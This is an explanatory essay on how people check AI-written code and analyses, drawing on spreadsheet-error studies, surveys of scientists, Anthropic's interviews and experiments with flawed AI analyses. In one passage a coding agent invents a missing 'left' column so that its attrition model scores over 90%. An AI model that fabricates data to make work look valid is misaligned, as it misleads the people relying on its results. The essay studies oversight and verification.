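Someone who found the wrong row range in 2010 and corrected nothing else would have raised the −0.1% figure only to 0.3%. Most of the gap came from the omitted years combined with the country weights, which were choices about what to calculate. The table therefore doesn't support the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), which attributes the −0.1% to a basic Excel error. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error but continued to give each country equal weight. Herndon and colleagues consider this weighting unjustified, though they concede that 19 years from one country may not deserve 19 times the weight of a single year from another.

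Recomputing the published average by hand would not have revealed an error. The seven countries in it had averages of 2.9, 2.4, 1.0, 0.7, −7.9, 2.4 and −2.0, which add up to −0.5. Dividing by seven and rounding gives the published −0.1. Counting the countries would have been more useful, since a range of 15 rows can't cover 20 countries.

But outsiders couldn't see the range. Reinhart and Rogoff had posted their data on debt and growth with full references to the sources, but not the exact series, years and methods behind their averages. Thomas Herndon, then a graduate student, repeatedly tried and failed to reproduce the results. One of his teachers, Robert Pollin, at first assumed Herndon had made the mistake, and it took about a month to convince him otherwise.

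When Herndon and colleagues first failed to replicate Reinhart and Rogoff's results, they could tell that something differed but not what. Reinhart and Rogoff sent them the working spreadsheet on 4 April 2013. With it, Herndon and colleagues could come close to the published figures and trace each step, and they posted their first paper 11 days later. An AI user who keeps the final table but not the code is in the same position as Herndon before he had the spreadsheet.

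### What may differ with AI-written work

People may find errors more easily in work they didn't write, which would help those who check an AI's work. Panko (1996), in *Hitting the Wall*, asked 72 business students to build a spreadsheet for a bid to construct a wall. Only 1.7% of the cells were wrong, but 38% of the spreadsheets contained an error, because the bid depended on a chain of cells. Nineteen students with wrong spreadsheets then tried to debug their own work, and only three succeeded. In two experiments by Galletta and colleagues, people who inspected spreadsheets prepared by the researchers found about half of the errors.

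Panko suspected that the thinking that leads someone to make a mistake also keeps them from noticing it later. The comparison is loose, though, because the only errors in his students' spreadsheets were ones they had already missed once, and he didn't tell them whether there were any to find.

The advantage could also disappear if the checker misreads the task the same way. Of the 30 errors in the wall spreadsheets, 17 were omissions, and in 11 of these the student forgot that each crew had two workers. That mistake lowers the bid for a brick wall from $1,373 to $998. A checker who also forgets the second worker will approve the bid, just as the shop manager accepted the script that ignored returns.

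A checker who didn't write the work also has to find out what each step is supposed to do. Bishop and McDaid gave their participants written rules, such as which employees could receive overtime pay. People who ask an AI system for an analysis often have no such rules. They also don't know whether the work contains any errors, whereas participants in these experiments usually have good reason to expect some. Both differences probably lower recognition rates in everyday use.

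Neat presentation could make errors easier or harder to find. Panko noted that the spreadsheets in Galletta's experiments were well designed and easier to read than what students produce, and he expected poor design to make errors harder to find. AI-written code is usually tidy too, which should make it easier to follow. But when tidy code is wrong, readers lack the clue they would get from a messy spreadsheet that its author may have been careless.

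The amount of material to check is a clearer problem. Panko's students spent a little over two minutes on each formula and still missed more than a third of the errors. At that pace, checking 400 formulas would take 15 hours, and an AI system can write that many in minutes. For scripts, detection rates from code inspection are probably a better guide than spreadsheet rates, and the code rates are lower. In one experiment that Panko cites in his 2007 paper, individuals found 23% of the planted errors in a program and teams of three found 44%.

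Many people check a large spreadsheet by looking it over to see whether the numbers seem reasonable. Panko considers this a good way to begin but found no evidence that it substantially reduces errors or catches the most serious ones. He also doubts that checking only the riskiest formulas is enough. If 10% of a spreadsheet's 10 complex formulas and 2% of its 300 ordinary ones are wrong, the complex formulas contain one error and the ordinary ones contain six. Panko therefore recommends that a team inspect every formula.

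## How researchers say they check AI-written code

People in the spreadsheet experiments looked for errors because a researcher asked them to, but someone who gets a script from an AI system decides alone whether and how to check it. The most detailed evidence on what scientists do then comes from accounts that O'Brien and colleagues analysed in September 2026.

### Collecting and coding the accounts

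The accounts come from an online survey that ran from 10 July to 25 August 2025, reported in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists who program* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025). The team recruited people through mailing lists and online groups for scientific programming, and by emailing 18,851 University of Michigan employees with "research" in their job title. They received 868 usable responses. Respondents who used AI for programming described one recent task and answered the question "How did you determine if the output of the generative AI tool was acceptable?"

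This produced 527 accounts. O'Brien read a random fifth of them and drafted one list of labels for tasks and another for checks. She and her two co-authors then independently labelled two batches of 25 accounts, discussing their disagreements after each. By the end, their agreement was 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. O'Brien labelled the rest, and the three settled 16 unclear cases together. They dropped 21 accounts that were too vague to label, which left 506.

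A check counted only if the respondent wrote it down. Someone who said they looked at the finished plot got the label for inspecting a plot but not the one for running the code, even though the code must have run to produce the plot. The counts are therefore too low for checks that people did but didn't mention. Some counts may also be too high, because the scientists were describing their own diligence and some may have exaggerated.

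The sample is also narrow. About 98% of respondents worked in the United States and 94% in higher education, and student research assistants were the largest group. ChatGPT was the main tool for 62%, while only 15 people named Cursor or Claude Code, the two tools on the list that can act as coding agents. O'Brien and colleagues write that their findings describe "a moment in computing that is already past".

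### Twelve kinds of check

| Check | Accounts | Share of 506 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | 267 | 52.8% |
| Inspecting the output | 114 | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 98 | 19.4% |
| Inspecting a plot | 82 | 16.2% |
| Using one's own knowledge or intuition | 56 | 11.1% |
| Consulting documentation or another reference | 45 | 8.9% |
| Comparing with a known or earlier result | 38 | 7.5% |
| Asking the AI to explain | 14 | 2.8% |
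| Running a test suite | 14 | 2.8% |
| Asking a colleague | 10 | 2.0% |
| Calculating by hand | 6 | 1.2% |
| Comparing with a second AI | 2 | 0.4% |

About half of the accounts (249) describe one check, 176 describe two, and 45 describe three or more. The other 36 don't describe any clearly enough to label.

Only six accounts mention manual recomputation. Comparing with a known or earlier result appears in 38, a count that includes both known-answer tests and agreement tests. The "running the code" category is much looser, since it includes people who only looked for an error message and some who may have compared the results with something.

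Nearly 29% of respondents said they regularly used unit tests, which are automated tests of small pieces of a program, but fewer than 3% mentioned a test suite in their account. Perhaps the others didn't bother with one for the task they described, or the task wasn't suited to one, as with a change to a plot. Professional software teams use such tests and review by colleagues to catch what one person overlooks. In most of these accounts, though, one person asked for the code, ran it, judged the result and accepted it.

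O'Brien and colleagues think it matters more whether a check brings in evidence from outside the exchange between the user and the AI than whether the check is formal or informal. A hand calculation, an earlier program or a colleague's opinion does so at least partly, while running the code, looking at the output or asking the same AI for an explanation does not. If documentation also counts as outside evidence, checks that use such evidence appear in at most 99 accounts, a fifth of the total. Sorting checks by their source of evidence seems better than sorting them by how much work they take. The manager who recomputed three orders without subtracting returns did more work than someone who glanced at last year's regional averages, but was less likely to find the fault.

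Some respondents also checked less as the work grew. One admitted to reading less of the code as it got longer and more complicated, and just running it instead. In the wider survey, people who typically accepted more lines of AI-written code at once felt more productive (r = .31), and no other factor that O'Brien, Parker and colleagues studied explained as much of the variation. Respondents who used testing, code review and version control less also felt more productive. These are correlations with a feeling, and some people may accept a long block of code and then revise it heavily. But feeling productive is clearly a poor sign that the code is right.

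### How the checks differ by task

About three-quarters of the accounts with a task label involve one of five tasks. For four of those tasks, running the code was the most common check, but people differed in how often they did no other checks.

| Task | Accounts | Running the code was the only check | More than one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data handling | 121 | 21% | about half |
| Debugging | 88 | 35% | 38% |
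| Mathematical and scientific computing | 59 | 12% | 58% |
| Statistical analysis | 55 | 13% | 51% |

Respondents usually began debugging by pasting an error message into the chat. Running the corrected code shows whether the message has gone, but it may not show whether the correction was a good one. If the shop manager's script stopped because some orders had no price, an AI system could "fix" it by deleting those orders. The script would then run, but its results would leave those orders out. The accounts don't show how many corrections were small syntax repairs and how many removed the error message but damaged something else.

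The fifth task was making plots. Of the 100 respondents who described it, 56 checked the result by looking at the plot. Several of them thought that was enough. One wrote that the result was "literally visually validated", and another said of plots, "I probably accept it immediately". Looking is enough to check a change of colour or line thickness, but it is a much weaker check when the code also filters, groups or averages the data first. A bar chart of the shop's sales without store S2 would show two bars of equal height and no sign that a store was missing.

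Researchers can rarely tell from a merged or filtered table what the code did to the data. Some respondents therefore tested the code on inputs with known answers. One of them "created two mock data files with a small number of entries" and ran the code on those. Another respondent checked for missing data by looking at whether the script had loaded the full range of dates. Others wrote only that they had eyeballed the result.

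People who used AI for mathematics or statistics were more likely to combine checks. Some compared the output with textbook examples or an older program's results. One ran a statistical script on a much smaller dataset whose regression result they already knew, and one confirmed a few electrical current balances by hand. Another looked for asymmetry in a matrix that should have been symmetric, which a computer can check for every entry. One respondent accepted a function with "heavy math that I didn't fully understand" after it gave the expected results on a set of test inputs. That is reasonable as long as the expected results didn't also come from the AI.

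### Confidence and checking

The survey also asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, their confidence in doing the task without AI, in the tool's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the tool's output. O'Brien and colleagues found almost no relation between confidence in evaluating the output and the number of different checks people reported (r = .05, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). An increase from the lowest confidence rating to the highest was associated with only about 0.2 more checks. Confidence in evaluating the output was more strongly correlated with confidence in the tool (r = .33) and with confidence in doing the task alone (r = .30).

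The last two correlations each explain only about a tenth of the variation. Confidence in the tool and confidence in oneself were unrelated (r = .02), so these correlations don't simply reflect a habit of giving high ratings.

One explanation is that trust partly replaces checking, so people who believe the tool is good at the task feel able to approve its output with little checking. The other is that short written answers measure checking poorly. Someone who wrote "I ran it" may have compared 50 values with an old table, but the count treats this as one check. The count also ignores quality, and one good known-answer test can be worth more than three quick looks. The survey can't show which explanation is right, but it does give a good reason not to take a colleague's confidence in AI-written code as a sign that they checked it in several ways.

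Respondents with less than about four years of programming experience tended to rate the tool above themselves, while those with more tended to rate themselves above the tool. More experienced programmers were also somewhat surer of their evaluations (r = .17), but they didn't report more checks (r = −.03). None of the five most common checks was clearly more frequent among them, though they may well do the same checks better.

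Confidence also varied with the task. Respondents who had made plots rated their confidence in their evaluation at 4.32 on average, compared with 4.07 for everyone else. Those who had been debugging averaged 3.86, compared with 4.19 for those who had not. Data handling made no clear difference, although errors in a merged table are much harder to see than errors in a line colour.

Other studies conflict on how confidence relates to critical thinking. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) summarises an earlier survey of 319 knowledge workers, from which O'Brien and colleagues adapted their questions. In that survey, people who were more confident in the AI were less likely to report thinking critically about a task, while people who were more confident in themselves or in their evaluation were more likely to. Akgun and Toker then surveyed 891 college students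 in the United States and Türkiye and found that confidence in working with the AI had no direct relation to critical thinking. How students divided the work with the AI and whether they actively reworked its output mattered more. Both surveys asked people to say yes or no to whether they had thought critically, an even rougher measure than a count of checks.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) avoids part of this problem because it reports an experiment that doesn't rely on people's descriptions of their own checking. Some participants received AI advice for a plan with a critical step removed. Their confidence was largely unrelated to whether they put the step back. Few people restored it, so the researchers treat this result with caution, but it fits Panko's finding that people are bad at noticing omissions.

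### Errors that researchers missed

O'Brien also interviewed 14 researchers at an American university for a smaller study, *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025), and read some of their chats with AI tools. Eleven said they ran the code and inspected the output, and most were confident they could catch errors. But the chats contained several errors the researchers had missed.

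One researcher asked ChatGPT for a program that followed the signal-processing steps in a published paper. It had to smooth a recording over a window of a certain length and merge events that lay close together. ChatGPT returned about 40 lines that ran without trouble, but the smoothing window was twice as long as it should have been. The block commented "merge close bursts" had no effect, so the program never merged any events. The researcher noticed nothing odd until the interviewer asked about it. Skimming the code might even have misled the researcher, because the comment makes the merging step appear to be there. Testing the program on a made-up recording with two events close together would have immediately shown that it didn't merge them.

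Another researcher asked ChatGPT to add a feature to about 250 lines of code that collected camera data. The new version left out the part that turned the cameras on, and the researcher lost a night's data before noticing. Comparing the two versions line by line would have revealed the deletion in minutes.

In a third case, a researcher asked ChatGPT which of two blocks of code to use to check that participants in an online experiment were paying attention. ChatGPT recommended one for its style and error handling. One block told participants to turn up the volume and try again, while the other didn't mention volume and allowed up to two more attempts. The choice therefore changed the experiment, but ChatGPT's answer didn't indicate this.

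Several of the 14 researchers also relied on the AI's own explanations. One accepted an unfamiliar function because ChatGPT "gave a good paragraph about it". O'Brien saw only some of the chats, so she can't estimate how often researchers miss errors, but she doubts that missed errors are rare because she found several cases among 14 people. The tools dated from around 2024, and newer models may make fewer mistakes of this kind.

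### Anthropic's interviews

Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work* (September 2026) gives a more favourable picture. The company used an interviewing program that runs on Claude to interview 129 people who had signed up for its courses on using AI, and 94 of them completed the interview. About half of the participants (51%) described checking Claude's work against something external, such as source documents, their own data, tests, another person or a second AI. Ten of them had used a second AI.

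The comparable share in O'Brien and colleagues' survey is at most 23%, even counting test suites and second AIs. But the two figures measure rather different things. Anthropic asked about all kinds of work, including research and writing, where looking up a source is a natural check. Its definition of "external" also covers comparisons with the user's own data, which O'Brien and colleagues would often have labelled as inspecting the output. People also give details in interviews that they omit from written survey answers.

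The participants were also unusually keen. They had chosen to take a course and then volunteered for an unpaid interview, and about two-thirds of those who answered the closing survey used AI every day. Anthropic doesn't claim that its findings apply to AI users in general. It has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells Claude, and it recommends its own checking tools in the report. A finding that committed users check carefully and learn from their mistakes suits the company, though the report does include the mistakes.

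Sixty-two participants named an obstacle to checking, most often a lack of expertise in the subject. Anthropic had expected time pressure to be the most common obstacle. Some people without a technical background had let Claude lead them through software projects in which they couldn't tell good code from bad. This fits the survey result that less experienced programmers trusted the tool more than themselves. On a five-point scale, participants rated themselves 3.9 for knowing when to verify, 3.7 for judging whether an answer was correct and 3.5 for judging whether it was complete, though the differences are small.

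Eighteen people described an error by Claude that they had missed at first. This count doesn't show how often people miss errors, because it leaves out errors that nobody found, and people remember dramatic failures better than dull ones. Half of the group said they now worked differently. Some asked Claude to quote its source before giving an analysis, some approved each step of a long task, and some had several AI agents check different parts of the work. These changes may help, but the interviews don't measure whether they do.

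Anthropic spot-checked its own analysis of interviews, which a language model had sorted into themes. A person reviewed at least 10% of each theme. When the review turned up inconsistencies, the team revised the instructions to fix the cause, had the model re-sort all the affected interviews and not just the sampled ones, and reviewed the new results.

Still, 10% of a theme can be very few interviews. The 51% is about 66 people, so the minimum review would be 7 of them. If the model had wrongly included 21 of the 66, even a reviewer who never missed a mistake would find none in a random 7 about one time in 17. For the 18 missed errors, the minimum is 2. To find interviews that the model wrongly left out of a theme, the reviewer would have to sample from all 129.

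### What people type to Claude

*The AI Fluency Index* (2026), a separate Anthropic study, examined what users did instead of asking them. A Claude model read 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges, and checked each one for 11 user behaviours. Users checked facts in 8.7% of the conversations, questioned the AI's reasoning in 15.8% and pointed out missing context in 20.3%.

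All three behaviours were less common in the 1,209 conversations where Claude produced an "artifact", such as code, a document or an interactive tool.

| What the user did | With an artifact | Without an artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Checked facts | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Questioned the reasoning | 13% | 16.2% |
| Pointed out missing context | 15.8% | 21% |

This is surprising because users in these conversations were more likely to explain their goal, give examples and ask for revisions. In the sample as a whole, 17.9% of users who asked for revisions also questioned the reasoning, compared with 3.2% of those who didn't, so one would expect more questioning in conversations with artifacts.

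Anthropic suggests that users may ask fewer questions about polished work because it looks finished. But many artifacts, such as page designs, contain few facts to check. Users may also check the work outside the conversation. This seems likely for code, since the most common check in O'Brien and colleagues' survey was to run it. A user who ran a script in another program, on a small file with a known answer, and found it correct would have had no reason to tell Claude, so the index would not record the check.

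## Analysts and business users shown flawed AI analyses

Surveys can't count the errors that people never noticed, but researchers can count them by giving people AI analyses with known faults. Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, watched 22 analysts who could see the AI's code and data. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave marketing and sales professionals only a written explanation of what the AI had done.

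### Ten analyses for 22 analysts

The analysts worked at a large software company. Eleven worked mainly in spreadsheets, six in code and five in visualisation tools. In the study's scenario, an intern had given a dataset and a question to an AI assistant and wasn't sure whether to believe the answer. The analysts had to decide whether the answer was right, and they couldn't ask the AI anything further.

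A side panel showed the goal of the analysis and a description of the data. The main panel showed the AI's explanation, and the analysts could click a button to see the code. A third panel held the original table, the tables after each major step and the result. The analysts could sort and filter all of these tables, and each had a summary with a chart of the values in every column.

The AI itself made the errors in the analyses. Gu and colleagues put 660 questions to GPT-4, sampled 50 that it got wrong, and gave those to Code Interpreter, the 2023 version of ChatGPT that could run code. It got 22 of the 50 wrong. The final set had eight wrong analyses and two correct ones. Because the researchers selected for failure, this mix doesn't show how often 2023 systems made mistakes, let alone current ones. How people look for mistakes has probably changed less than how often AI makes them.

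### Procedure checks and data checks

In a procedure check, the analyst reads the explanation and the code to find out what the AI did. In a data check, the analyst looks mainly at the tables to see whether the data make sense. Analysts often used both kinds of material at once, so Gu and colleagues classified each step by what the analyst was mainly trying to find out.

The 22 analysts carried out 52 reviews and began 41 of them by checking the procedure. They often turned to the data once something looked wrong. On 31 occasions, an analyst had noticed a possible problem but hadn't yet settled whether it was real. In 17 of these, the analyst checked the data next, and in 13 of the 17 the analyst had been checking the procedure until then.

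One analyst reviewed a flight-booking analysis by checking the AI's explanation, then its code, then the result table. The question was which city had the most incoming flights, and how many each airline had with a week left until departure. The analyst saw from the explanation that the AI had applied its filters in the wrong order. After reading the code, the analyst suspected that the AI also hadn't grouped the rows by flight, so several bookings on one flight would count as several flights. The analyst then opened the result table and confirmed that the answer was wrong.

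### Which faults the analysts noticed

Gu and colleagues wanted to describe behaviour, not measure a detection rate. But their appendix lists the steps of every review, so readers can count the reviews of each wrong analysis in which the analyst noticed an issue.

| Question | What was wrong | Reviews in which the analyst noticed an issue |
|---|---|---|
| Top five Nivea products by rating | Left out products under "Nivea Men" | 4 of 4 |
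| Most common television frequencies | Cleaned one messy column and ignored correct values in others | 4 of 4 |
| Hotels that ranked worse than in 2021 | Misread a marker column named "2021" as the rank that year | 5 of 6 |
| Films with the best return on investment | Kept rows with bad budget figures | 4 of 5 |
| City with the most incoming flights | Filtered in the wrong order and counted bookings as flights | 4 of 5 |
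| Cheapest time of day to fly to Chennai | Compared the lowest fares instead of the average fares | 3 of 6 |
| Items bought in November and returned | Counted units instead of different products | 2 of 4 |
| Languages of shows within each genre | Worked out the percentages the wrong way round | 2 of 5 |
| All | | 28 of 39 |

The last three are specification errors, and analysts noticed an issue in only 7 of 15 reviews of them, compared with 21 of 24 for the other five. The division is a little loose, since counting bookings as flights also means calculating the wrong quantity.

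The figure of 28 out of 39 (72%) is probably too high as a detection rate. An analyst who noticed an issue may have noticed the wrong one, or decided later that it didn't matter. Analysts also noticed issues in 6 of the 13 reviews of correct analyses. Everyone had just completed a tutorial with an error in it, so some of the 28 may reflect well-founded suspicion more than insight into the fault.

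Several successful quick checks relied on ordinary knowledge. One analyst saw *Jurassic World* in a list that should have contained only Bollywood films. Another thought that 2,800 flights "felt like a lot" for one day and went back to the AI's procedure to find out why. Comparing two tables also worked well. In the Nivea analysis, an analyst saw more than five products with a rating of 5 in the original table, but the AI's top five included lower ratings. The analyst traced the discrepancy to the missing brand.

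Other quick checks could not have revealed the fault. For the analysis of languages and genres, one analyst said that percentages adding up to 100 would make them "feel confident just at a glance". Suppose drama has 30 Hindi and 20 Tamil shows, and comedy has 10 Hindi and 20 Tamil shows. The AI's method gives drama as 60% Hindi and 40% Tamil. It should have shown that 75% of Hindi shows are dramas and 25% are comedies. Both pairs add up to 100, so the check would not expose the error. The record of this analyst's review lists no issues.

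A quick check can also raise a false alarm. One analyst found a different number of rows than expected in a merged table of directors and actors, although the AI's analysis was correct. Row counts are easy to misjudge in such a merge because a film with two directors and ten actors produces 20 rows, one for each director-actor pair.

### Five returned items or two

The analysis of returned items shows how a careful check can confirm a wrong answer. The intern's question was "How many items purchased within the month of November were returned to seller?" The table had one row per order, with a date, a product code, a quantity and a status. The written goal made clear that the company wanted to know how many different products might have quality problems.

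The code selected the November orders, narrowed them to those with the status for returned goods, and added up the quantities. Each step ran correctly. In the paper's illustration, the output was 5, but only two different products had been returned. Five is a fair answer to the intern's question as worded, since "items" can easily mean units, but it is wrong for the company, which wanted the number of different products.

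One analyst recomputed the AI's figure by hand from the original data before accepting it. But the analyst used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be, and so expected it to be the number of units. The result matched, and the analyst concluded that the AI was right. The check failed because the analyst had adopted the AI's definition along with its method.

Checking a few orders at random would also have been unlikely to help. Quantities ranged from one to four, and most orders were probably for a single unit, so the number of units and the number of orders would be the same for them.

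The analyst could have exposed the fault by writing down what one "item" was before reading the explanation, then counting the different product codes among the returned orders. A known-answer test would also work if each possible meaning of "item" gave a different answer on the test table. Three returned November orders are enough: one for three units of product A, one for a single unit of product A, and one for a single unit of product B. Counting different products gives the correct answer, 2, whereas counting orders gives 3 and adding up quantities gives 5.

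The AI sometimes made this easier by stating how it had interpreted the data. In the hotel analysis, it wrote that it was "assuming" that the "2021" column held the rank for that year, and two analysts caught the misreading from such statements. Gu and colleagues report that people often noticed errors faster when the AI stated its assumptions.

### Marketing professionals with only an explanation

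Virk and Liu recruited ten people through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. All worked in marketing, sales or business development, had a degree and used marketing data at least once a month. None had professional experience in programming or data science.

Participants read eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from an imaginary television company. The tasks included choosing a model to predict sales, finding the best price, and explaining sudden peaks. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, wrote and ran the code and then explained its methods and results. Participants saw only the explanation, which the researchers had corrected where it didn't match the code. They could check the procedure as described, but unlike Gu and colleagues' analysts, they had no intermediate tables to examine.

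Every task included a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words and then list its shortcomings. They earned $8, and the three who did best received another $6.

Even so, participants didn't detect any flaw consistently. Only one person found many of the flaws on the combined list, and everyone missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. Half noticed the most obvious flaw, which was that the AI had tried only $1,000 when asked to find the best price between $800 and $1,200. Most missed that the AI had ignored holidays and seasons when it explained peaks in sales, although their effect on sales is basic marketing knowledge. No one named a variable that the AI should have added to its sales model. As in Panko's spreadsheet experiments, people were worse at noticing omissions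 than errors.

Virk and Liu also classified the flaws that participants found. Of these, 72.2% involved technical content, 33.3% involved marketing, and 40.7% required neither kind of knowledge, with some overlap between the groups. These are shares of the flaws found, so they don't show that people detect technical flaws more reliably than other flaws. The paper gives the total as 79, but no whole number of flaws out of 79 equals 33.3% or 40.7%. All three percentages fit a total of 54, so they may be based on a different count.

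Some of the flaws are also debatable. The AI looked for the best marketing plan only within past levels of spending and other factors, and all ten participants accepted this. Virk and Liu count it as a serious flaw because spending more than ever before is an obvious strategy. But the task asked for "reasonable ranges", and a model's predictions for spending levels outside its data are often unreliable. People who don't raise one particular objection wouldn't necessarily have trusted the whole analysis.

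A clearer example is the model that predicted sales. The AI reported that it had the lower mean squared error (the average squared difference between predicted and actual sales) of two candidates, at about 133,936,095. The square root of that figure means a typical prediction was off by roughly 11,600, but readers can't judge whether that is large without knowing average weekly sales. The AI had also tested the model on a fifth of the data, which is five or six weeks. One marketing associate saw no "obvious deficiencies" in the method. A chief marketing officer objected that "we're just supposed to trust the results" and wanted to see data or a chart. Asking for this kind of data check requires no statistical training.

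### Steps, alternatives and other changes to the interface

Virk and Liu suspected that people overlooked the AI's decisions because long paragraphs hid them, or because people couldn't think of another way to do the work. They tested both ideas in a second survey with 18 new participants and new AI answers to the same eight tasks. Each participant saw four answers divided into numbered steps and four that also offered two alternatives for each step.

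Numbered steps clearly helped with only one flaw, the single price.

| Format of the answer | Participants who noticed that the AI had tried only one price |
|---|---|
| Paragraphs (first survey) | 5 of 10 |
| Numbered steps | 8 of 9 |
| Numbered steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

Even this improvement is uncertain. If the format made no difference, a gap at least as large as that between 5 of 10 and 8 of 9 would occur by chance about one time in seven. The answers were also new, so the two groups read different text, and this flaw showed the largest improvement among many. The small samples make the negative results uncertain too. When none of ten people finds a flaw, the detection rate among similar professionals could be as high as 26%, by the same calculation used for a run of clean spot checks.

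Participants who saw the alternatives found the most flaws on four of the tasks, although the flaws were not directly related to the alternatives. On three others, participants did better when they saw only the steps. Some found the alternatives too technical. For the sales model, the AI offered other statistical methods and measures of error. A marketing manager can't easily judge whether "gradient boosting" would beat a random forest, and choosing between them wouldn't reveal that the test covered so few weeks. Alternative readings of the question might help more. Listing units, orders and products as possible meanings of "items" would have directly addressed the fault in the returns analysis, but neither study tested this.

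*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) presents two interfaces for checking an AI's assumptions. One shows the assumptions next to the code at each step, and the other lists all the assumptions and the plan for the whole task. The user can edit them in either interface. For spreadsheets, *TableTalk* (2025) describes a tool called ColDeco, which splits a long formula into helper columns and highlights representative rows, so the user can see where a value goes wrong without having to read the formula.

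Such changes may make checking faster without making it more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people who reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code. They tested three summaries of the agent's work on 12 people, who found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They then used these results to build a new interface, which they tested on another 12 people.

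With the new interface, participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster. Their accuracy hardly changed (0.18 standard deviations), and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process, and much the same thing had misled the analyst who miscounted the returned items.

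### Expertise, motivation and the missing alternative

Lack of coding skill explains few of the misses. Nine of Gu and colleagues' analysts said they were very comfortable with programming, and they noticed an issue in 14 of their 18 reviews of wrong analyses. The other analysts did so in 14 of 21, and the difference could easily be chance. A program manager who had never written code noticed a problem in the hotel analysis, while a software engineer with seven years of experience did not. Knowing what it means to filter, group or merge a table seems to matter more than knowing Python. One analyst who had never used Python worked out the steps in SQL, a language for querying databases, and compared them with the AI's explanation and comments.

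Lack of motivation explains little of what the marketing professionals missed in the survey, since they were warned about errors and offered a bonus. But reviewing eight analyses for $8 is different from deciding about one's own budget, and Virk and Liu accept that people might detect more errors in their usual work. People at work also don't usually get a warning before every result, so they might instead detect fewer.

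The best explanation for missed specification errors seems to be that readers think of only one meaning and so have nothing to compare the answer with. The evidence comes mostly from a few individual cases. This explanation fits the ignored holidays less well, because those participants already had the relevant knowledge and didn't apply it. Virk and Liu think people have difficulty using familiar knowledge in an unfamiliar technical setting, and some of their participants had little interest in studying the method.

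### Experiments with newer systems

Silent errors remain common in difficult data analysis. *Fail Loudly* (2026) reports results for two AI agents on 1,054 test tasks. DS-STAR made silent errors in 405 of them (38%). RADAR, which adds checks while the analysis is running, made them in 289 (27%).

People who work with such agents also let serious faults through. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals half an hour with a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company. The dataset didn't record who had left, and the instructions stated this.

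On its own, the agent made up the missing column. It might, for example, mark everyone with long hours and few meetings as having left, then train a model to predict that mark from hours and meetings. The model scores above 90% because it learns the agent's own rule, so the score is not evidence about who really left. A reviewer would find the fault by asking where the "left" column came from, but not by recomputing the accuracy, which would give the same result.

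Eleven of the 20 participants submitted work with this fault, all of them among the 15 who presented a trained model. The original job-application task allowed several days, and some participants may have known about the problem but run out of time to fix it, so these figures don't quite measure detection. Ma and colleagues found that experts more often broke the task into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions, but finished less. People who delegated more finished more but were more likely to submit an invalid solution. Participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident, but their work was no better.

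In an experiment with database queries, AI help saved time without improving accuracy. According to *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), people who already knew SQL answered 46% of 120 questions correctly with an AI tool that wrote the queries and 64% with an ordinary database program. The difference could be chance (p = 0.08), and the AI tool timed out on 11 questions for one participant. Without those 11, its score is about 50%. With the AI tool, 34 of the 65 wrong answers came from queries that ran normally and returned plausible results. With the ordinary program, 26 of 43 did, so people also make silent errors when they write queries themselves.

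*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) measured how many errors one person caught while supervising a lead agent and several supporting agents in three real experiments. The person caught 12% of the supporting agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. These percentages include only errors that someone eventually found, and an agent may have fixed many of them before the person could look. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person often found them by looking at plots and asking whether the results made physical sense.

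## A full audit of a study written by Claude Code

People rarely redo an AI's whole analysis, so they rarely learn what their checks missed. In January 2026, Andy Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, had Claude Code update one of his published studies. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent and can also fetch data from the web. Graham Straus, a doctoral student at UCLA, then did the same update without AI. *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?* (Straus and Hall, 2026) compares the two versions.

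Claude did the work in less than an hour, and Straus took several days to verify it. In *The 100x Research Institution*, an essay in his newsletter Free Systems, Hall puts the cost of Claude's work at about $10. He estimates that a very skilled graduate student would need two full days for the update and cost about $1,040. At those prices, few people will pay for a full audit of every AI-written analysis.

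### The original study

In *Universal Vote-by-Mail Has No Impact on Partisan Turnout or Vote Share*, Thompson, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked whether one party gains when officials mail a ballot to every registered voter. They compared counties in the same state, whose voters chose among the same statewide candidates. They could do this because California, Utah and Washington introduced the policy county by county. Comparing different states would have been misleading, because the states that adopted the policy already leaned Democratic.

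Their method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that the Democratic share of the vote rises from 50% to 54% in a county that switches to universal mail voting, and from 46% to 49% in a county that doesn't. The first county gained four points and the second gained three, so the estimated effect of switching is one point. A regression makes this kind of comparison for all counties and elections at once:

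Democratic share = β × mail + county constant + state-election constant + error

Here "mail" is 1 if the county has adopted the policy and 0 if it hasn't. The county constant accounts for lasting differences between counties, and the state-election constant for whatever affected the whole state in that election. β is the estimated effect, and a value of 0.01 means one percentage point.

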